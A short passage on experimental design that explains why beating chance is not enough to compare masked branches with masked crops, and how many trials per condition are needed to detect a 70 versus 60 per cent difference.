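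Comparing the masked branches with the unconstrained branches measures what the masks add, and comparing them with the masked crops measures what learning adds. Beating chance would not be enough, because if the masked branches and the crops both scored 60 per cent, each would be ten standard deviations above chance, but learning would have added nothing that people could detect.

Measuring that second gap takes more trials than showing that people score above chance. With 100 trials in each condition, scores of 70 and 60 per cent would differ by only 1.5 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 70 and 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test would need about 350 independent trials in each condition.
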